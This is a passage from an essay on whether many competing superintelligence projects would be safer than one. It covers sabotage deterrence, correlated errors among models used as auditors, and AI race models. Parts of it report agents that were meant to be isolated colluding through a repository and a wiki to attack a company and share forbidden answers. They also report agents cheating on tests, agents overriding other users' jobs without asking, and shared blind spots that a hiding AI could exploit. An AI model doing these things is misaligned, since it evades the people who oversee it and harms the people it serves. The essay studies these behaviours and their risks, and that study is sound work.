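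The threat would escalate in steps. A state that detected a rival's bid for superintelligence might first secretly corrupt the rival's training runs, then attack openly with cyberweapons, and finally bomb data centres or power plants. The rival could back down at each step. If both sides understand this in advance, neither should make the attempt, and nobody has to attack. Hendrycks suggests drawing one red line at a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research without people.

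Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say the threat is credible because frontier projects are vulnerable. The projects' data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. This kind of deterrence requires at least two states that can find and damage each other's data centres, but it doesn't require many frontier projects. A state with little frontier AI of its own might qualify. If the threats worked perfectly, the result would be close to a pause, since no state would dare to cross the line.

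Critics doubt that anyone can draw the line clearly enough. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the development of superintelligence altogether, points out that a developer can approach full automation in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. OpenAI's agents, for example, have been completing a growing share of research tasks without help, and it is hard to say what share should prompt China to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons after a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. But research automation increases gradually inside a company's own computers, which makes it harder to notice than a sudden blackout.

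AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* develops this point about visibility. The deterrence proposal depends on states watching each other's progress, and its supporters want inspections to help. MIRI finds the reasoning circular, because a state would have to threaten sabotage to win inspections but would need inspections to know when sabotage is justified. The state could threaten something other than the AI project instead, but that comes close to blackmail.

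MIRI also argues that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it, because developers monitor training closely and can restart from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have hit. According to MIRI, the American and Chinese teams in war games about AI have often sabotaged each other, and both carried on more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might not stop, and say the aim is to gain some years until a more verifiable arrangement is ready. A delay may be enough to preserve the balance of power. If the leader is seven months ahead, sabotage that delays it by seven months removes the lead. But the leader can retaliate with its own sabotage, and may well be more effective at it because it has better AI.

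A deeper problem is that the arrangement only works if security is mediocre. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says projects must be secure enough to keep their models from criminals and terrorists, but open enough that rival states can monitor and sabotage them. That range is narrow, and companies that took security seriously would probably exceed it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if a project could resist cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on threats to launch missiles, which it considers dangerously unstable.

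A country that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project might not follow through. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that the US declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, particularly if they weren't certain that superintelligence would bring dominance. The US could also refuse to accept sabotage by hardening its data centres, hiding its progress and promising massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than sabotage without agreed rules.

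Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence, whether or not anyone plans for sabotage. They are right that states would be tempted to attack anyway, and clearer warnings might prevent some mistakes. They also reject comparisons with nuclear retaliation, because a state would strike before its rival succeeded. That removes some objections, such as the need to know who attacked, but makes others worse, since a government would have to start the fighting based on a guess about a rival's research. Sabotage threats seem more useful as a reason to negotiate than as a long-term safeguard.

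### Countries without frontier projects

Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and most of Europe have little chance of matching the American or Chinese frontier. Forethought suggests that they instead make themselves hard to abandon. Some supply chips or chipmaking equipment that the US needs to stay ahead of China, and they could demand guaranteed access to frontier models in exchange. They could also host data centres, buy large stakes in AI companies, or adopt the technology so widely that cutting them off would cost the companies a lot of money.

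Access may be more valuable than it seems. If several companies sell similar models, they push down each other's prices, and much of the profit goes to whoever owns the factories, expertise and customer relationships that AI works with. Most of those are outside the United States, which gives middle powers one reason to want several American companies to survive.

A country that depends on a foreign AI supplier needs an alternative in case the supplier cuts it off. Forethought considers China the only credible one, so US allies would have to be willing to sell their chips and equipment there instead. It admits that this is far outside what allied politicians would currently consider. Threatening to do so would give the allies no leverage unless Washington believed them, and even then it might damage the alliance before they had gained anything.

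Forethought's more drastic ideas are meant for a time when everyone takes superintelligence seriously. Allies could ask for kill switches that let them destroy the machines in American data centres if the US broke its promise. Britain and France could keep nuclear forces able to survive a first strike. Or middle powers could insist that any superintelligence refuse to help conquer them. That refusal would be binding only if it survived retraining, new laws and even an attack by the US government on the AI's data centres. The US would in effect be permanently handing military power to a machine, and other countries would find it almost impossible to check that the US had done so.

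These options depend heavily on timing. A country that controls an essential part of the chip supply chain has real influence in 2026, but a superintelligence with robots might build a substitute for that part. Acting early is also risky, because it could alert governments to superintelligence, and they may then speed up the race to build it. Forethought also concedes that more independent powers could mean more wars.

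### Diversity takes work

Buterin doubts that many AIs would stay in balance because of his experience with a simpler system, Ethereum. The network, which he co-founded, is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. People who want to help run it lock up some of its currency as a stake, and their computers, called validators, vote on new entries. The validators run programs called clients, which separate teams write in different programming languages to the same specification, so a bug in one client is unlikely to be in the others. According to *Client diversity*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, attackers slowed down the dominant client in 2016, but the network kept going because the other clients did not have the same weakness.

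The network treats an entry as permanent, or "final", once validators with two thirds of the stake have voted for it. eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical handbook by Benjamin Edgington, explains how the damage from a bug depends on the faulty client's share.

| Faulty client's share of the stake | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Under one third | The others still have over two thirds, so entries continue to become final |
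| Over one third | If the client stops, the others fall short of two thirds and nothing becomes final for a time |
| About half | If the client follows wrong rules, the ledger splits in two, and the split could be permanent in three to four weeks |
| Two thirds or more | A wrong version of the ledger could become final in about 13 minutes |

The even split takes weeks because Ethereum gradually confiscates the stake of validators that don't vote. On each version of the ledger, the absent validators lose stake until they have about half of what they started with. The validators still voting then hold two thirds of the remaining stake and can make their own version final.

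In January 2022 Edgington put the share of one client, Prysm, at 68.1%. A serious bug in Prysm could have made a false ledger permanent before anyone had time to intervene. By Buterin's figures, Prysm's share fell from over 70% to under 45% by November 2023, and he insists that people brought it down by coordinating, not through any automatic market process. Coinbase (2022), one of the large companies that run validators for customers, likewise describes the community rallying around the problem early that year. It says that it built the software it needed to use a second client safely and had 65% of its validators off Prysm by May.

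The effort proved useful on 4 December 2025, when a bug disabled nearly all computers running Prysm. Participation in voting dropped to 75%, and the network missed 18.5% of the expected blocks of new entries over about four and a half hours. According to Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems*, users noticed little because other clients kept working. If Prysm had still had its 2022 share, the bug would have pushed participation well below the two thirds the network needs.

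By then, however, Lighthouse had replaced Prysm as the dominant client. *Client diversity* gives Lighthouse a 42.7% share in October 2025, and Lido, a service that pools users' stakes, put it at 50.95% for the last quarter of the year, up five percentage points in twelve months. Prysm's team thought Lighthouse might have passed 56% after the outage, which they called dangerously close to the level at which a bug could make a wrong ledger final. The estimates differ partly because clients don't always identify themselves. *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* found that few validators switched after the outage, so the concentration probably built up before it.

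Having several programs also doesn't protect against a weakness they share. In May 2023 participation fell to about 31% at one point, although Prysm ran only a third of the network, because at least one other client had trouble with the same unusual messages. AI models that resemble one another may also share weaknesses.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, because Ethereum has exact thresholds based on counting votes, and no rule defines when an AI company has become too strong. But the differences mostly favour Buterin's argument. Ethereum penalises validators more harshly when many fail together, which gives them a financial reason to avoid the most popular client, yet two thirds of them chose it. Customers of AI companies have the opposite incentive, to buy the best model. Validators can also change their software within months, but nobody can transfer a lead in AI capability between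 companies that easily.

### Can law keep several projects alive?

Buterin argues more broadly that many markets have turned out to be natural monopolies, where one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Frontier AI looks like a candidate, since training a model is very expensive and running another copy costs comparatively little. Millidge adds that human organisations become less efficient as they grow, because people pursue their own interests and communicate badly. Copies of one AI might avoid both problems, and size would then remain an advantage for much longer.

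Hadshar and Davidson expect rising costs to reduce the number of projects, though not necessarily to one. If building AGI costs $100 billion and the market is worth $300 billion, two companies can each take $150 billion and make a profit. This assumes that competition doesn't change total revenue, but two companies selling nearly identical models would cut prices, and their combined revenue could fall below the $200 billion they had spent. National rivalry may do more to keep a second project going, because China and the United States would each probably fund their own project at a loss rather than depend on the other's.

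Antitrust law is the traditional way to restrain monopolies within a country, but it is slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020 and did not win until 2024, and the court still had to decide on a remedy. American law also allows a company to become a monopoly by having a better product, which is how an AI leader would probably become one. No antitrust authority covers the whole world, so nobody could order an American leader to make room for a Chinese one.

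Rules on access could act faster. Hadshar and Davidson suggest forcing the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It might also have to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms. The maximum lag would shrink as progress accelerated. Competitors would be at most a year behind the leader if effective compute grew tenfold in a year, and at most a month behind if it grew tenfold in a month. Hadshar and Davidson think such measures, done well, could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely.

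This rule has problems too. Nobody knows whether a tenfold difference would itself be decisive. Every company that buys the weights is another place to steal them from. The US government would have to know which models the leader has in-house, since otherwise the leader could leave its best one undeclared. It would also be very unlikely to make American companies sell weights to Chinese ones, so the rule would protect the balance among American companies, but the balance between states would still depend on deterrence.

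Buterin's last objection is the hardest to answer. A self-improving AI may pull ahead too quickly for anyone to correct the imbalance, and he sees no force that could restore the balance once AIs are stronger than people. Regulators would have to impose access rules before then, while the leader still looked like an ordinary successful company. On the hyperbolic curve, most of the gap opens in the last three months, which is less time than Coinbase needed to move its validators.

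If several projects are this hard to maintain, it might be better to accept a single project and restrict what it can do. This would at least end the race among Western companies. Hadshar and Davidson describe a project that could only carry out the basic training of models and test their safety. Private companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them, so the project could not charge monopoly prices or use its best systems for political lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a plan for this that seems nearly robust enough. A company with competitors shares its technology because it would otherwise lose business. A monopoly would share because of a policy, which its managers or the government could reverse once the project was powerful.

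They conclude that how well projects are governed matters more than how many there are. A monopoly with real checks could be safer than many badly regulated companies. But for either approach to go well, the US government would have to be competent at running a single project or regulating several, and a government that failed at one would quite likely fail at the other.

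## Would rival AI systems check one another, and would people keep any power?

Suppose antitrust law and national rivalry keep ten frontier projects running. The companies would have good reasons to watch one another, but AI systems would have to do much of the watching, because people can't read everything that thousands of AI agents produce. If all ten systems tend to miss the same flaws, ten projects may provide little more checking than two. Even if the systems restrained one another perfectly, people might have no say in what the systems did.

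### Why models resemble one another

Developers train their models on much of the same text from the internet. They also use similar methods, since researchers publish some of their work and take unpublished knowledge with them when they change employers. Most developers buy Nvidia chips, which favours designs that run well on those chips. Some also train new models on the output of existing ones, a practice called distillation, which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of in early 2025. Distillation can cheaply copy another model's abilities, but it can also copy that model's errors.

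When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often pick the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens for 349 models on 12,032 questions, and for 71 models on a second set of 14,042. When both models were wrong, they agreed 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Pairs from the same company agreed more, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when the two came from different companies. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

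Random guessing is too low a baseline, though, because exam writers include tempting wrong answers, and people who get a question wrong tend to pick those too. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues more generally that nobody can say models agree "too much" without deciding how often independent models would agree. The result also depends on which models and questions are included. And some errors that the best models share may not be errors, because answer keys contain mistakes.

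Accuracy by itself also makes models look alike. Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on 81% of them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that removes this effect:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A score of 0 means two models agree no more often than expected, and the maximum is 1. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so question difficulty explains little of the trend.

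Newer evidence suggests that how much models' errors overlap depends heavily on which models one picks. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' answers strayed on 62 tasks. Eight of the models strayed on nearly the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90 between any two. Claude and Gemini, which strayed least, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other and below 0.20 with the other eight. By that measure, ten models would behave like about three independent ones. The low correlations for Claude and Gemini seem to contradict the finding that better models are more alike, but they may be partly noise, because models that rarely stray leave few errors to compare.

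It would help to know in advance which models are likely to fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used file-compression software to score how much models differ from one another. With the best of four compression programs, models that differed more failed together less often on nine of ten benchmarks. But the association was weak, and with two of the programs it was indistinguishable from zero. Regulators couldn't yet use such a score to decide whether two projects count as separate.

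Models also give similar answers to open-ended questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 such questions to 25 models, 50 times each. They compared the meanings of the answers using a standard score, on which 1 means identical. Answers from different models had average scores of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to advertise a phone case, a DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

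Part of that similarity comes from answering the same question. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that when two answers to the same prompt gave different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than the original comparison implied. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Metaphors and exam questions don't show whether models would miss the same act of sabotage, but they do show that switching suppliers often changes the answers less than one might hope.

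### What a second checker is worth

Suppose an AI auditor misses 10% of the dangerous flaws in a piece of software. If a second auditor also misses 10%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, the two together miss only 1%. In general, if each auditor misses a share p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two auditors each miss 10% of flaws, a correlation of 0.5 between their misses raises the share that both miss from 1% to 5.5%. A correlation of 0.9 raises it to 9.1%, so the second auditor adds little. Adding more auditors may not solve the problem, because if 5% of flaws lie in a blind spot that every model shares, even a hundred auditors will miss them. An AI trying to hide something would look for those flaws, so even the average miss rate may be too optimistic.

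AI judges also tend to favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. One large Qwen model, from Alibaba, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of those from a Llama model, from Meta. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Llama model had scored higher, with 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Judges also favoured similar models from other companies, and the bias persisted after Goel and colleagues allowed for differences in accuracy. This is probably because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself.

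Kim and colleagues simulated how such agreement could affect hiring when 20 employers each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked applicants independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none. Some of those people were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the difference is error. But an applicant whom the models misjudge can't count on the next employer to judge them differently. Similarly, if one AI auditor wrongly dismisses a warning, the next might dismiss it too.

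Diversity may not require separate owners. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that one organisation could combine many different algorithms into a single system that performs at least as well as the separate ones, and often better. This is convincing as a way to catch mistakes but weak as a protection against domination, because the system's owner can remove any part that keeps raising objections.

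### Would they collude or report each other?

Diversity might also make collusion harder. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an internal software repository as a message board and organised an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Two months later, investigators reported that agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German public wiki, mostly to help one another with their tasks. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) built a small game to study how such cooperation starts.

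In the game, copies of a model take a four-question quiz, and each copy has private notes with two of the answers. The rules forbid sharing answers or using anyone else's. The copies can all write on a wiki, but it has no search function or list of pages, so one copy can read another's page only by guessing its exact title. Tan and colleagues measured how often a copy read a missing answer on another copy's page and then got that question right. Averaged over five models, this collusion rate rose from 17% with two copies to 56% with 128.

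Mixing models from different makers lowered the rate of collusion, because they tended to choose different titles. Two copies of Google's Gemma picked the same title 64% of the time and two copies of Qwen 30%, but a Gemma copy and a Qwen copy matched only 5% of the time. Groups made up half of each model colluded less than the average of the two single-model groups, but the difference shrank from 15 percentage points with four copies to 11 with eight and 6 with sixteen. Copies mostly found other copies of the same model, and in a deployment of thousands each of those communities could be large enough to cause trouble. The difference in titles would hardly matter on a wiki with a search box.

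The choice of model mattered more than mixing. In groups of 16, Gemma copies colluded in 73% of their opportunities, while copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never did. When Tan and colleagues removed the rule against sharing, the Claude copies' rate rose to 55%, so they had been able to coordinate but had followed the rule. Rival projects can therefore add safety if at least some of them train models that follow such rules, even if the models otherwise reason in similar ways.

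Models also vary widely in how often they report another agent's misconduct. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, set up 420 teams, each with three copies of one model and a fourth agent that the researchers controlled. Every copy had a programming task with a faulty test, so it could pass all the tests only by cheating. In a third of the teams, the fourth agent sent a message saying that it had cheated and that everyone did. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user about this message in at least 90% of its final reports, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 87%. The other five models did so in at most 20%. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, never read the message, so the experiment didn't test whether it would report it.

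The experiment also showed that cheating can spread. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time when the fourth agent stayed silent, 98% after it admitted cheating and 45% after it described reporting the problem honestly. Ozer and colleagues ran 60 more teams in which the three models came from different companies. Cheating rose from 60% to 72% after the confession, so using different companies' models didn't obviously protect the teams, although the sample was small. The confession also made reporting easy. A real rival's model would be unlikely to announce what it had done, so the auditor would first have to find out.

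If the systems stay rivals, people might gain influence by choosing between them. Suppose two AI systems each have a strength of 100 and people have a strength of 5. Whichever system wins people's support has the advantage, so both have a reason to offer them something. If one system's strength rises to 110, it can beat its rival and people combined, and it no longer needs anyone's support. People can therefore decide which system wins only while the gap between the systems is smaller than people's own strength, which shrinks relative to the systems' as AI improves. The two systems could also make a deal with each other, since each would be a far more useful ally to the other than people would be.

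### What many agents cost

AI systems that serve different people can interfere with one another even when none of them is hostile. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served a whole group with a team in which each user had a separate agent, using 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their work. In another, the agents had to fit urgent patients into a clinic's full calendar by moving other people's appointments. The other two involved merging software changes before a deadline and arranging group orders or bookings.

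The single agent did better in all four settings, even when the separate agents could send each other messages. For group orders and bookings, it met a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 in the other three settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Task | One agent for all users | One agent per user | One agent per user, with the best fix |
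|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | Beat the single agent in groups of 4 and 8, but not 16 |
| Merging software before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Booking urgent patients | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

The teams failed in different ways. As groups grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything with the computing budget fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often shut down or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, but Opus 5 never did. These interventions usually went with a higher total score. This is a small example of a group doing better because its stronger members override the rest. In the group orders, some agents paid before reading the other agents' messages.

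The best fixes were fairly simple. With the computing budget, it helped to add an agent that directed the others and told them to do the most valuable work first. In the clinic, clearer instructions alone made the teams outperform the single agent. Blocking payment until an agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the group orders that Opus 5 had previously got wrong.

These were teams of copies of one model doing everyday tasks, not frontier projects competing for control of the world, but the results still bear on the argument for many AIs. An agent that serves everyone is a bit like a small singleton, and people will be tempted to use it if it does the job better than separate agents. The fixes let users keep their own agents, but someone needs the authority to impose those fixes. A shared workspace may have no such authority, as Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge, and there is none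 over rival states either.

### A balance that leaves people out

Buterin doubts "polytheistic AI" partly because one system might pull ahead, but he also fears that people would end up as pets even if superintelligent AIs were friendly. His example is the Culture, the fictional civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, where machines called Minds run everything and people live long, pleasant lives. Humans occasionally carry out important missions, but a Mind could usually have done them better. People could be treated well by AIs, and even choose among them, without having any control over how society is run.

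The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a harsher version of this point in a 2024 essay, *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*. He distinguishes between an AI that could take over by itself, a group of AIs that could do so if they coordinated, and a group whose members never coordinate. In the last case, each system takes some power for its own purposes, and together they leave people with none. Because the AIs don't need to cooperate, detecting collusion would not be enough to prevent this. Strong powers have often kept a balance among themselves at the expense of weaker ones. In the late 18th century, Russia, Prussia and Austria did so partly by dividing up Poland, which no longer existed as a state by the end of 1795.

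People might also lose power without any AI trying to take it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines competing companies that adopt AI tools to help their managers. The tools work so well that companies with fewer human managers outperform the others, and boards gradually hand most decisions to AI. Automated companies then trade mainly with one another, in what Critch calls a "production web". Their products seem wonderful, but nobody understands the whole system well enough to say where it is going. Eventually the companies use up things that people need but machines don't, such as clean water and breathable air.

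Critch's story is worrying because there is no villain to stop. If one company pauses to protect people, its competitors take its customers and the process continues. Adding more companies makes this worse, since each is less free to act differently from the rest. But the story requires governments to fail for a long time. Voters notice when the air becomes hard to breathe, and a state with a functioning army could shut factories down. The state would therefore have to lose either the will or the ability to act before the damage became obvious.

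*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains how that could happen. Institutions serve people reasonably well today partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers as well as the soldiers and officials whom Buterin feared machines would replace, and companies need workers and customers. AI could replace people in many of these roles, one at a time. A government that got most of its revenue from automated companies would have less reason to listen to voters, much as some oil-rich states can ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need. The losses could reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depended on workers could spend their profits lobbying for laws that made it easier still to do without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe without any sudden leap in AI capability or any hostile system.

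Accounts differ on the order of events. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has AI taking over jobs first, so that people can no longer afford basic necessities. It therefore places much of the remedy outside AI development, in how society adopts the technology and provides for people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A pause would interrupt that progress, whereas parallel projects would let it continue with more participants.

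None of this has happened on a large scale, and institutions may prove more durable than these accounts suggest. Retired people, for example, do no paid work, yet politicians in most democracies court them because they vote. But their votes count because other people enforce the results of elections. If machines did that work, votes would count only if the machines, or their owners, respected the results.

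### Keeping people in charge

Property rights could protect people who no longer have anything to sell. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that AIs would need law to deal peacefully with one another, and that they would hesitate to rob people if doing so weakened the rules that protected their own property. This argument works better with many AIs than with one, because a single dominant system has no rivals to fear. People could also grow richer with only a small share of the economy. If the economy grew a thousandfold while their share fell from 100% to 1%, they would still be ten times richer in total.

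People would also have only 1% of the wealth to use in influencing everything else. That might be enough for comfort but not for a balance of power, and people who own nothing today would depend on others to share. Hanson's argument also assumes that robbing people would weaken the law among AIs. Powerful groups have often kept strict rules among themselves while taking land from outsiders. A legal system could similarly protect contracts between AIs while treating human claims as a separate, less important category.

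A second reply is to give many people AIs loyal to them. A person's AI could read the contracts and laws she had no time to study, and negotiate with other people's AIs as quickly as they negotiated with each other. If such systems were widespread, a politician or company that mistreated people would face millions of capable AI representatives. This requires much more than keeping ten projects running, since all ten could serve a few governments and large investors.

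The evidence on similarity is a problem for this plan. Millions of personal AIs might be copies of half a dozen models, so one hidden flaw, or one secret instruction from a developer, could affect a large share of them at once. According to *Worse Together*, loyal agents can also produce a bad result for the people they serve. Wealthy users could afford to run more copies of better models. An owner who checked every decision would be slower than one who let the AI decide, so even loyal AIs could end up with most of the practical control.

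Tools that improve human judgement address this last problem more directly. An AI could explain a proposed law in terms a voter understands, check a politician's claims, or forecast what a policy would do. Where models from different makers disagree, people could see what to examine more closely. But the models often make the same mistake, and then there is no disagreement to notice. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the instructions reliably produced more varied answers, so variety is at least easy to get, although varied answers can still all miss the same fact.

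Buterin wants to go further and eventually connect human brains to computers, so that people remain part of the thinking instead of only approving its results. Medical implants already let some paralysed patients control a cursor, but that is very far from keeping up with a superintelligence. Simpler tools to aid human judgement could be ready much sooner. They would matter most while governments and companies still need human approval, because being better informed is of little use to voters once their votes no longer decide anything.

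## Does competition between projects make catastrophe more likely?

The rivalry that keeps companies in check can also make them careless. While one developer spends six months testing a model, a competitor may release a better one. If the less careful competitor then causes a large enough accident, everyone suffers, including the developers that took their time.

### A race in which safety costs speed

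*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition could make catastrophe more likely. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

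Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is 1, a team that skips every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in capability. If μ is 5, capability matters much more than risk-taking. The teams also have a level of enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so with an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

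When two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1 and neither knows its own capability or the other's, they choose the same safety level, s, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Winning is worth s to it, so it gains sε. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, its chance of disaster also rises by ε, so it loses ε/2. Each team stops lowering its safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = 1/2, which makes the chance of disaster 50%. Both teams would do twice as well if both kept to complete safety, but each would then gain by lowering its safety a little.

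For ignorant teams, safety is s = μ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. With five teams instead of two, safety drops to 1/5 and the risk rises to 80%. The table shows the risk for μ = 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
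| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, lower enmity between teams always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. If skill matters a lot (μ = 5) and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

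Teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, even their own. With two teams, μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, the risk is zero if they know nothing, 33% if each knows its own capability and 42% if each knows both. But if enmity is low and skill matters little, as in the right half of the table, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than only their own.

When all capabilities are public, the winner's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The closer the second team is, the fewer precautions the winner can take without losing its lead. This counts against the proposal for parallel projects, which tries to keep the projects close together.

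The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down. A commenter in *AI Arms Race*, a discussion on LessWrong, objects that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. That seems right for everyday reliability, since customers don't want an AI that deletes their files. The objection is weaker for rare disasters, because a company can sell an AI system for years without learning that it has failed to guard against them.

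### Newer models of the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Every company would lose its whole stake in a catastrophe, but each considers only its own losses, and finishing early improves its chance of winning the market.

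In this model, a company accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the industry's cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's numbers, the threshold is 5.0% for two companies, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. An industry that set one speed for everyone would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%.

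The resulting chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. A common rule for all three companies would cut the risk from 75% to 6% and lengthen the race from 18 months to 69. The 75% is an assumption Gan borrows from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of these numbers is more informative than their size. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

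Gan also assumes that an extra company adds no danger if everybody keeps to the same speed. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, companies may slow down once there are more than three. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five companies.

Competition doesn't have to produce a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster becomes possible only when the leading AI gets ahead of it. Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high they hold back without any agreement, because a disaster would end their own profits. At intermediate risk, either pattern can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

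*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three zones in a simpler game. As *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes it, each company advances by 1 in a round if it develops safely and by 1.5 if it doesn't, but each unsafe round adds to the chance that it loses everything at the end. If companies must choose between always developing safely and never doing so, unsafe development is the only stable outcome when its risk of ruin is below about 52%, and safe development is the only stable outcome when that risk is above about 92%. These thresholds are worryingly high, but they depend on the size of the prize. Players in the experiment also took more risks when they fell behind, so a laggard may be more dangerous than the leader. In the game, an unsafe company ruins only itself, but a real catastrophe would ruin the careful companies too,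 so they would gain less from their caution.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite conclusion to Armstrong and colleagues about whether it is safer for competitors to know each other's capabilities. If firms can hide their best models for a while, one can build a lead before the other responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to anything afterwards. Real companies can respond, so openness about capabilities probably does more good than harm.

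Another of Gan's results is encouraging for parallel projects. If every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and self-interest would lead them all to slow to the pace of the common rule. Close rivals are much less dangerous when cutting corners can't put one of them in front. Hadshar and Davidson's idea of making the leader sell access to its models would have some of the same effect. But companies could still keep some research private, and a delay before publication would give the publisher a head start. Foreign rivals would also read whatever companies published.

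### Drawing from the urn

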